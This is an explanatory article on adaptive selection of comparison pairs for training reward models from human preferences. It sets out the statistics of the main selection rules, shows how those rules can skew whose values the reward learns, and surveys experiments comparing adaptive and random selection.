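# How adaptive query selection in preference learning can distort which human values get learned

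## Preference comparisons, reward models and adaptive questioning

Preference learning means inferring what people value from the choices they make between alternatives. AI developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact, or how much caution a medical answer needs. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt, called a comparison pair, and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, higher for those that raters tend to prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer a machine's objective from qualitative judgements instead of numerical rewards. The approach later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

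Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in November 2026, puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten. Collecting answers for a pool of a million comparison pairs would therefore cost at least a million dollars. A developer who can afford only 5,000 answers could draw the pairs at random or use adaptive selection. In adaptive selection, an algorithm fits a provisional reward model to a first batch of answers, estimates which remaining pairs would be most informative, sends those to raters, refits the model and repeats the process. The formula that ranks the candidate pairs is called the selection rule. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ran such a loop in batches of 50, and at that size 5,000 answers take a hundred rounds. By the end, raters have seen only the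 half percent of the pool that the algorithm selected, and that selection could affect which values, or whose, end up in the reward.

### From choices to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer response, but the choice alone doesn't show whether that was because of the correct name, the hedge or the fuller sentence. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater feels. Lambert's book, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early project that used an eight-point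 scale, but its developers reduced the ratings to a simple preference for one response over the other before training.

To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

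Suppose two responses score 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of answers will favour the higher-scoring response. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each answer carries a penalty of $-\ln \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If two responses score 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks the higher-scored response and 1.31 when the rater picks the other, so surprising answers affect the fit most. In practice the reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Theorists often study a simpler version, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$,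 where $\phi$ is the list of numbers (features) that a language model uses to represent the prompt and response, and $\eta$ is a list of weights, one per feature, estimated from the answers. Fitting then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

The reward matters because developers train AI models to raise it. As Liu and colleagues write the standard objective, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The best possible result has a simple form:

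$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The exponential makes the trained model sensitive to small errors in the reward. With $\tau = 0.5$, a response that scores one point higher than its rival gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, in relative odds, even if that point is the reward model's error. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that reward models also have uses outside training, such as reranking candidate responses, filtering data and automating evaluation, so a skewed reward can affect an AI product in several ways.

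### How an adaptive test works

Psychometricians, who measure abilities and other mental traits, faced the problem of choosing questions long before AI developers did. A computerized adaptive test chooses each new question based on the examinee's earlier answers. Someone who correctly answers a question of medium difficulty gets a harder one next. Designers aim to reach a given precision with fewer questions than a fixed test needs.

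Psychometricians call each question an item. The two-parameter logistic model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out in its standard form, describes an item by two numbers and an examinee by one:

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-a_i(\theta - b_i)]}.$$

$P_i(\theta)$ is the chance that an examinee of ability $\theta$ answers item $i$ correctly. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which that chance is one half. The discrimination $a_i$ measures how steeply the chance rises around that point. A high value means the item separates people just below $b_i$ from people just above it.

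The test then needs a measure of how much one answer would reveal. The usual choice is Fisher information, which for this model is

$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\, P_i(\theta)\,[1 - P_i(\theta)].$$

For an examinee whose current ability estimate is $\theta = 0$, an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has an information of 0.25. An item with difficulty 2 and the same discrimination has an information of only 0.10, because the examinee would get it right just 12% of the time. The examinee would also get an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 right 12% of the time, but its information is 0.42. Item selection therefore depends on discrimination as well as unpredictability, and a highly discriminating item can be worth asking even when its outcome is fairly predictable.

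*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes an adaptive test that repeatedly picks the item with the most information at the current ability estimate, observes the answer and updates the estimate. The standard error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information, so four items providing 1 unit of information each reduce it to 0.5, as do sixteen items providing 0.25 units each.

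### One examinee or many raters

The same mathematics applies to comparison pairs. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* derive the selection of both test items and comparison pairs from the principle of measuring where uncertainty is highest. For a pair whose responses differ in features by $\Delta\phi$, the information in one answer is $P(1-P)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that one response is preferred. This is a matrix because the reward has many unknown weights, whereas the simple test has one unknown ability. It is large when the responses differ a lot and $P$ is near one half.

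| | Adaptive test | Adaptive reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the ability $\theta$ of one examinee | the weights $\eta$ that score every response |
| Fixed beforehand | each item's difficulty and discrimination, estimated from earlier examinees | each pair's features, taken from a language model |
| Who answers | that one examinee | many raters |
| What the result describes | the examinee | in principle, everyone the reward is meant to represent |

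The algebra of testing fits preference learning well, but a crowd of raters takes the examinee's place, and the fitting treats them as one person. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard preference model implicitly gives all raters the same underlying preferences. Zhao and Jun's theory also assumes that a single true set of weights generates every answer.

When an examinee has an even chance of getting a test item right, the item is at the limit of that person's ability, so it is sensible to ask it. In a crowd, an even split can mean either that every rater finds the two responses about equally good or that half of them firmly want the frank response and the other half firmly want the cautious one. A single-score model that fits these answers well predicts 0.5 in both cases, so $P(1-P)$ is at its maximum in both.

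Some experimental results suggest that adaptive selection may help less when preferences come from many raters instead of one. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences (2026)* presents an adaptive method for simulated control tasks with a single rater. Its main experiments use an artificial rater that always picks the option with the higher true reward. When the researchers used preference labels from a crowd of real people instead, none of the methods they compared did better with adaptively chosen pairs than with random ones. Disagreement among raters may not be the cause, because real people are also noisier than an artificial rater. The researchers leave the case of several raters to future work.

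The other difference is that adaptive testing starts with more information. Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, assume that the test's designers have already calibrated every item, but nobody has calibrated a new pool of comparison pairs. Preference learning also has far more to estimate. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a response as represented by Llama 7B, a fairly small language model. With one weight per feature, 5,000 answers provide little more than one answer per weight. Where answers are sparse, the reward depends on what the model extrapolates from other pairs.

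Adaptive selection is not harmful in itself. Lee and Li prove that the usual estimate of an examinee's abilities converges on the true values even when each item depends on earlier answers and the test never repeats an item. One condition is that the chosen items together cover all the abilities being measured, which a rule that looks only one item ahead may not guarantee. But in preference learning, the error bound that Zhao and Jun use does not hold for adaptively collected answers, so the version of their algorithm that has a guarantee ends by asking raters about all the chosen pairs again and fitting the reward only to the new answers. Both results assume that the model of how people choose is correct.

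### Distortion

When that assumption fails, the choice of questions can change what the reward model learns. In an invented example, half the prompts in a pool come from people asking about medical results, and raters prefer the franker response to these 80% of the time. The other half come from people in mourning, where raters prefer the franker response 40% of the time. The reward model has a single weight, for frankness, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of it. In a representative sample, the franker response wins 60% of the time, so the fitted weight is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about +0.41. If a selection rule instead draws 80% of the questions from the mourning prompts, the franker response wins 48% of the time and the weight becomes −0.08. The reward model then slightly penalises frankness on all prompts, including those about medical results, even though the raters' preferences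 are the same.

Distortion is the gap between the reward learned from adaptively chosen pairs and the reward the same method would learn from plentiful pairs that represent the intended raters and prompts. It differs from noise, which is the random error of a small sample. The standard error of the 48% figure is about 5 percentage points with 100 answers and 0.7 with 5,000. Collecting more answers in the same proportions therefore makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure without shrinking its 12-point gap from the representative one.

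The proportions matter in this example because the model has only one frankness weight. A model with a separate weight for each topic would learn +1.39 for medical prompts and −0.41 for mourning, whatever the proportions, provided that each topic got enough answers. The single-weight model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces how people really choose. In general, the fit minimises $\sum_q w(q)\,L_q(r)$, where $w(q)$ is the share of answers spent on pair $q$ and $L_q(r)$ is the average penalty of reward $r$ on that pair. If some reward matches people's choices on every pair, it minimises every term, and the shares don't affect the result. If none does, the fit is a compromise that depends on the shares. A selection rule changes those shares, so it can change which reward a misspecified model learns.

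The gap can take three forms. Distortion by rater group means that the learned reward predicts some groups' choices worse than the representative reward would, usually to another group's benefit. Groups can differ for good reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. Lambert considers it an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal. The representative reward is not neutral either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a standard Bradley–Terry fit can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody openly chose for trading one person's preferences against another's. Distortion is the effect that the selection of pairs adds to this.

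Distortion by value dimension means that the reward gives a quality such as frankness or caution more or less weight, relative to other qualities, than representative answers would support. This is hard to detect from the reward model's output, which is a single number. *CSPF* (2026) notes that when reward models score overall preference, an improvement in the total can hide a decline on a particular dimension.

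Distortion by topic means that the reward is wrong for some subjects in a way that a representative collection would have avoided. Small topics are most at risk. If prompts about mourning made up 2% of the million pairs, 5,000 random draws would include about 100 of them, but a selection rule might ask ten questions about mourning, or a thousand. With ten, the reward for those prompts is mostly extrapolated from other subjects, while with a thousand, a model that shares its weights across topics applies the preferences of mourners to prompts about tax and cookery. Distortion by topic can also overlap with other forms, as in the frankness example, where an imbalance in topics led to a wrong weight on a value dimension.

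## Which pairs each selection rule asks for

One popular selection rule favors pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally, while another favors pairs for which the model's prediction is most certain. In the formulas below, $p = \sigma(\eta^\top z)$ is the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers the first response, and $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features.

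### Near-ties

Uncertainty sampling asks the pairs whose outcome the current model finds hardest to predict. Its usual score is the entropy of the predicted answer,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which measures unpredictability in bits. A pair with $p = 0.5$ scores 1 bit, like a coin toss. At 0.8 the score is 0.72, and at 0.95 it is 0.29. Ranking pairs by entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how close $p$ is to 0.5, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out. The rule is cheap and works with any reward model, because it needs only the model's predictions.

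A predicted tie can occur because the two responses are nearly identical, perhaps differing by a comma, or because they differ a lot in ways that cancel out, as when one is franker and the other warmer. Both pairs have an entropy score of 1 bit, because the score doesn't measure how much the responses differ. But a rater's choice between the nearly identical responses would teach the developer almost nothing.

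### What one answer reveals

Fisher information has such a term. Let $y = 1$ if the rater picks the first response and $y = 0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of one answer is

$$\ell(\eta) = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

When $\eta$ changes, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)\,z$. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

$$\nabla\ell = \left[\frac{y}{p} - \frac{1-y}{1-p}\right]p(1-p)\,z = (y-p)\,z.$$

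Fisher information is the average of this slope times itself, over the answers the model expects. The average of $(y-p)^2$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$, so

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]\,zz^\top = p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

Answers near a tie are the noisiest, but they are also the most informative because they respond most to a small change in the scores. Information is the square of this sensitivity divided by the noise. The sensitivity and the noise both equal $p(1-p)$ here, so the information does too.

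Suppose the reward has a single weight, currently estimated at 1. A pair with $z = 0.1$ has a predicted probability of 0.52 and information of 0.0025. At $z = 1$ the information is 0.20. It peaks at 0.44 when $z$ is about 2.4, where the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer the first response, and falls to 0.09 by $z = 6$. Uncertainty sampling would choose the pair with $z = 0.1$, although an answer to the pair at the peak gives about 175 times as much information. Very lopsided pairs are still poor questions. Shen and colleagues compare them to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result is little help in judging either player's strength.

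With many weights, a rule has to turn the information matrix into one number. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant

$$\Big|\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top\Big|.$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. The criterion rewards variety: in a model with two weights, a batch of pairs that all have the same $z$ has a determinant of zero, however informative each pair would be alone. Shen and colleagues describe the aim as a balance between covering the feature space and asking about moderate score differences. They also test a version that drops $p(1-p)$ and looks only at coverage, and a "past-aware" version that adds the information $M$ from earlier answers. Adding one more pair then multiplies the determinant by

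$$1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z.$$

The quantity $z^\top M^{-1}z$ is the variance of the estimated score difference. It is large when $z$ points in a direction that earlier questions have covered little.

Searching for the best batch among 20,000 candidates is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues approximate it by starting with the whole candidate set and keeping the pairs whose removal would lower the determinant fastest. Each pair's score is again $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$, but $M$ now includes the information in all the candidates. A pair therefore scores highly when it is unlike most of the pool. In a pool dominated by everyday requests, this rule selects a disproportionate number of unusual pairs, and it can select two that resemble each other.

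In a small simulation, the same researchers placed 1,000 points in a plane, gave the true reward two peaks, and used each rule to choose 200 comparisons per round. Entropy sampling paired points of nearly equal reward, and the resulting pattern looked much like random selection. D-optimal selection repeatedly used certain anchor points, pairing each with several others.

Other researchers change the formula because they want something other than accurate weights. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, want to put items in the right order, and derive the score

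$$p(1-p)\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}$$

from a bound on the number of misordered pairs. Squaring it doesn't change the ranking and gives $[p(1-p)]^2\,z^\top M^{-1}z$. This is the past-aware D-optimal score with an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, so the rule leans further towards near-ties.

Zhao and Jun lean further still. Their goal is to predict correctly which response wins in every pair, and they don't need to know by how much. Their greedy rule scores a pair by

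$$D(z) - |\hat\eta^\top z|,$$

where $D(z)$ is the half-width of the confidence interval around the predicted score difference. If the difference is $2 \pm 1.5$, the winner is already clear and the score is −0.5. If it is $0.1 \pm 0.4$, the winner is in doubt and the score is 0.3. A rule that looks only at the width of the interval would ask the first pair.

This can concentrate many of the questions on a few pairs. In Zhao and Jun's analysis of unrelated pairs, the number of answers needed to settle a pair with true score difference $\Delta$ is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)\Delta^2]$. If 99 pairs have a difference of 1 and one pair has a difference of 0.1, the near-tie would need about 44% of all the answers. A rule that evens out the interval widths would give it about 1%.

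### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can predict 0.5 because it has too little data about the reward, which more answers would fix, or because the answers really do split evenly, which more answers would only confirm. Bergström and colleagues use the standard names for these two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's true parameters, and aleatoric uncertainty remains in the answers however much data the developer collects.

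Entropy combines the model's uncertainty about a person's preferences with the noise in that person's answers. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) explain in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that this does no harm when every question is equally noisy, because the noise adds the same amount to every score. With yes-or-no answers, the noise varies from question to question, so a rule based on entropy alone can keep choosing questions with noisy answers even after the model has learned how noisy they are.

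Ensemble disagreement measures the epistemic part. The developer trains several reward models on the same answers, for instance from different random starts, and asks about the pairs on which the models' predicted reward differences vary most. The ensemble represents the range of rewards that are still plausible given the answers so far. Liu and colleagues write the underlying score as a posterior variance, $\mathrm{Var}\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$. For a linear reward, this is approximately the $z^\top M^{-1}z$ of the D-optimal rule. The variance shrinks as answers accumulate, even if those answers split evenly.

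Houlsby and colleagues' own rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), subtracts the aleatoric part from the total:

$$\text{BALD} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the plausible reward models, and $p_\theta$ is the prediction of model $\theta$. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Their difference is the expected information gain, which is how much one answer should reduce uncertainty about $\theta$. If ten plausible models all predict 0.5, BALD is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits, because the answer would not help distinguish between them. If five predict 0.95 and five predict 0.05, the averaged prediction is still 0.5, but BALD is $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits, because either answer would be strong evidence against half the models.

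Variance and BALD can rank pairs differently. Suppose two plausible models predict score differences of 4 and 8 for one pair, and −1 and +1 for another. The variance is 4 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so ensemble disagreement selects the first. But both models predict that nearly every rater will choose the same response in the first pair, so BALD scores it at only 0.008 bits and selects the second, which scores 0.16 bits. When the plausible models differ only slightly, BALD is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$, so it ranks pairs as past-aware D-optimal selection does.

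### Batches and prompt diversity

BALD was designed to choose one question at a time, with the model refitted after each answer. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, note that refitting after every answer takes too long in deep learning, so users usually take the pairs with the highest individual scores as a batch. If forty pairs about the same tax question all score highly, all forty can enter the batch, even though the first few answers would make the rest redundant. *BatchBALD* avoids this by scoring the pairs in a batch jointly. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, consider joint scoring too computationally demanding at the scale of language models and propose a hybrid called BAL-PM that needs less computation.

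BAL-PM adds a term for prompt diversity to BALD:

$$\hat U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\,\hat{\mathcal H}\big(X_{\text{chosen}}\cup\{x\}\big).$$

$\hat U$ is the BALD score, computed from an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model. $\hat{\mathcal H}$ measures how widely the chosen prompts would be spread if the algorithm added prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. To estimate the spread, the algorithm represents each prompt as a point in the language model's feature space and computes

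$$\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big).$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, and $n(x)$ is the number of already chosen prompts within $D(x)/2$ of $x$. $d$ is the number of features, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt scores well if it lies in a sparse region and the algorithm has chosen few prompts near it. The algorithm updates $n(x)$ after each pick but doesn't update the BALD scores until raters have answered the whole batch.

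Spreading questions out in this way does not make them representative. If the 2% of prompts about mourning lie far from everything else in feature space, the diversity term raises their share of the questions above 2%. The term also depends only on the prompts, so a batch can cover hundreds of subjects even if every question tests the same thing, such as whether raters prefer the longer response.

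### Active preference learning

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, take the opposite approach to near-ties. Their algorithm has no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparison pairs themselves and treats the change in a response's probability as its score:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}.$$

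Here $p_\theta$ is the current language model, $p_{\theta_0}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. In each round, the algorithm

1. draws a large random batch of prompts and ranks them by the entropy of the language model's own output, $-\mathbb{E}[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)]$, estimated from eight sampled responses;
2. keeps the highest-ranked prompts (4,000 in an experiment on film reviews, 2,048 in one on summaries of Reddit posts) and has the current model write two responses to each;
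3. selects the 128 pairs with the largest predicted margin, $|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$;
4. collects the preferences and trains the model again from its starting point on everything gathered so far.

The entropy in the first step is high when the model could reply to a prompt in many different ways. Uncertainty sampling uses a different entropy, which measures how uncertain a rater's choice between two finished responses is. Muldrew and colleagues also test, and recommend, a simpler version that skips the first step.

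Muldrew and colleagues favor large margins because of DPO's training rule, which weights each answer by $\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the model predicts a margin of 3, the weight is 0.95 when the answer contradicts the prediction and 0.05 when it agrees. If the model predicts a tie, the weight is 0.5 for either answer. Selecting large-margin pairs is therefore meant to find confident mistakes, and they found many when they examined the selected pairs.

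This argument holds only if the model is often wrong. At a margin of 3, the average weight exceeds the 0.5 that a tied pair gets only if the model is wrong on more than half of such pairs. If the model were right as often as it predicts, about 95% of the time, the average would be 0.09. Muldrew and colleagues rely on the early rounds, when the model is still often wrong. Pairs with large margins may also produce larger updates because their responses differ more. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in these experiments, so the results don't show what the rule does when human raters disagree.

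Two papers from 2026 describe the margin step in opposite ways. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as choosing the largest margins, as the original algorithm does. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as choosing the smallest and attributes that rule to Muldrew and colleagues. If Xu and colleagues ran what they describe, their results for this baseline come from a rule that selects near-ties and provide little evidence about the original algorithm.

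### Indifferent raters and divided raters

None of these formulas contains a term for who is answering. In an indifferent pair, every rater answers at random. In a divided pair, half the raters choose the frank response 95% of the time and the other half choose the cautious one 95% of the time. If each answer comes from a randomly drawn rater and the developer doesn't record which one, the frank response wins the divided pair with probability $\tfrac12(0.95) + \tfrac12(0.05) = 0.5$. The answers to both pairs look like fair coin tosses, so no rule that uses only those answers can distinguish the pairs.

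The rules differ in how long they keep selecting a pair. The table gives the score each rule would assign to either pair, assuming that each pair has its own feature direction of length 1 and that the model starts with a standard deviation of 1 for the score difference. After 400 evenly split answers, the standard deviation is about 0.1.

| Rule | Score | Before any answers | After 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
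| Uncertainty sampling | $H(p)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ensemble disagreement | $z^\top M^{-1}z$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| BALD | total minus average entropy | 0.14 bits | 0.002 bits |
| D-optimal, past-aware | $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$ | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Bergström and colleagues | $p(1-p)\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}$ | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Zhao and Jun, with a half-width of two standard deviations | $D(z)-\lvert\hat\eta^\top z\rvert$ | 2 | 0.2 |
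| Muldrew and colleagues, margin step | $\lvert\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\rvert$ | 0 | 0 |

If the developer allows repeat questions, uncertainty sampling can keep selecting either pair indefinitely. If each pair may appear only once, it moves on to similar pairs. Raters don't have to be split exactly evenly for this to happen. If 60% of raters belong to the frank camp, the predicted probability is 0.59 and the entropy is still 0.98 bits, well above the 0.72 bits for a pair on which 80% of all raters agree.

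Zhao and Jun's score for a tied pair shrinks but stays above zero, while the score of every settled pair falls below zero. Once the other pairs are settled, the rule keeps choosing the tied pair. Their guarantee assumes that no pair has a true score difference of exactly zero, so it does not cover a tie. When raters disagree with each other, a pair can have a difference close to zero even though every rater has a firm opinion.

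BALD, ensemble disagreement and past-aware D-optimal selection shift from both pairs to others as evidence accumulates. D-optimal selection without the past-aware term does not account for earlier questions, so it can choose the same kind of pair in every round.

In a real pool, the two pairs would probably not have equally large feature differences. Raters are often indifferent because the responses are much alike, whereas responses that firmly divide raters must differ in some way. If the divided pair's $z$ is three times as long, one answer to it carries nine times the Fisher information under the model. The information-based rules then select the divided pair first because of its longer $z$, without using any information about the division.

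Telling the two pairs apart requires a record of who gave each answer. If a rater sees two very similar versions of the divided pair, their answers agree about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the indifferent pair. The reward model also needs parameters that can represent this difference. Liu and colleagues describe models in which the score depends on information about the rater as well as the response. With such a model, BALD can distinguish the pairs. For a new rater whose camp is unknown, it scores the divided pair at 0.71 bits and the indifferent pair at zero.

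Those 0.71 bits, however, are information about the rater. Every new rater belongs to an unknown camp, so BALD would keep selecting the divided pair long after the model had learned what both camps prefer. Houlsby and colleagues provide a version of BALD for such cases, which counts information about the parameters of interest but not about "nuisance" parameters. If the developer treats camp membership as a nuisance parameter, the divided pair's score falls to zero once the model has learned both camps' preferences. If the developer wants to know how large each camp is, the camp sizes are parameters of interest, and the pair remains worth selecting until the model has estimated them well.

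## What adaptive selection gains over random choice

Random pairs represent the pool on average, so adaptive selection is worth the risk of distortion only if it saves enough answers. Published comparisons disagree about how much it saves. Some selection rules match random choice with at least a third fewer answers, while others do worse than random choice from the same pool.

### Experiments that favour adaptive selection

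In theory, adaptive selection can need far fewer answers than random choice. In the earlier example of 99 clear pairs and one near-tie, random choice asks about every pair equally often, so it needs about 44 times as many answers as a rule that drops each pair once its winner is clear. Zhao and Jun prove more generally that, with $d$ unrelated pairs, one of which has a small difference $\epsilon$, the number of answers grows roughly as $d/\epsilon^2$ when questions are spread evenly and as $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ under their greedy rule. Real savings should be much smaller, because real pairs share features and few developers need to settle every near-tie.

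Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a public set of human choices between AI responses. They used a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters to turn the text into features, and trained only the weights on those features. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and eventually came close to the greedy rule, so it looks like a poor choice when only a few comparisons can be labeled.

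They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Melo and colleagues found that their BAL-PM algorithm, which combines BALD with prompt diversity, needed 33% fewer human labels than random selection on a dataset of Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on one of news summaries. At a 33% reduction, 5,000 adaptively chosen labels replace about 7,500 random ones, which saves about $2,500 if each label costs a dollar.

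Simulated raters allow more controlled tests. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık trained each reward model on 68 answers about simulated robot movements, 60 of them to questions selected adaptively or at random from a pool of 150,000 pairs. They used BALD with five ways of estimating the model's uncertainty, and measured how well each version predicted held-out answers over the course of learning. Adaptive selection clearly beat random selection for three of the five, with gains on their normalised scale of 0.12 for an ensemble and 0.04 and 0.03 for two other methods. Their own method gained only 0.01, which could be chance, and the fifth, dropout, lost 0.02. Their method with random pairs did better than the ensemble with adaptive pairs by about 0.04, so changing how the reward model learned helped more than changing the questions.

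The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). Its algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to a level that took a conventional pipeline more than 200,000. The conventional pipeline collects all its choices on responses from the starting model before training. The paper's algorithm updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, it also generates 16 responses and selects for comparison the pair on which an ensemble of 100 reward models disagrees most.

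Only that last step is adaptive selection. A version that updated just as often but asked about two random responses out of the 16 also beat the conventional pipeline, so the tenfold saving comes partly from frequent updating and partly from adaptive selection. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million choices by extending the fitted curves well beyond their data. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated all the choices.

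### Experiments in which random choice did as well or better

A selection rule can also do much worse than random choice. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, 40 of the 100 pairs were close comparisons that all tested nearly the same thing. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those pairs, collected little information about the rest, and performed much worse than every other method, including random selection.

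*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with five adaptive rules on the same prompts. Thirty language models answered each prompt, the rule picked two of the answers, and an AI judge chose between them. The researchers used the resulting data to fit a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model by DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on standard benchmarks. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

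| Rule | Pair it looks for | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | the pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two responses that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | a strong response and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | one response that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
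| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The first three adaptive rules, which come from earlier research, all produced worse fine-tuned models than random choice did. The two new rules, which select for large quality gaps, produced better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset collected without adaptive selection.

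Much of the fine-tuning gain may not come from learning preferences. Melikidze and colleagues also tested a recipe that uses no judge. It always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model and labels the large model's response as preferred. This recipe produced the best fine-tuned model (+0.137) but the worst reward model (+0.100). Most of the benefit of large-gap pairs in fine-tuning may therefore come from contrasting good writing with bad, which provides little information about what people value when they disagree.

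Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with the large-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues in online DPO, where the language model keeps generating new responses as it trains. They used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges supplied all the preferences. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Across 27 combinations of dataset, language model and judge, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17. Many differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but some were not. With GPT-5 mini judging harmlessness, one small Qwen model had a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with adaptively chosen pairs.

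Adaptive selection prevented some training collapses. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness with a judge called Beaver, it lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks with random selection and none with adaptive selection. The three runs behind that average varied widely, because some collapsed and others didn't. The protection was unreliable on general instructions. With a judge called Skywork, Gemma 2B lost more than 9 points under both methods, and with a weaker judge, a Llama model collapsed only under adaptive selection.

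The adaptive version also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for the random one. The extra time is a serious drawback when an AI judge answers cheaply. It matters less with human raters, since 64 answers at a dollar each would cost far more than three minutes on one graphics processor.

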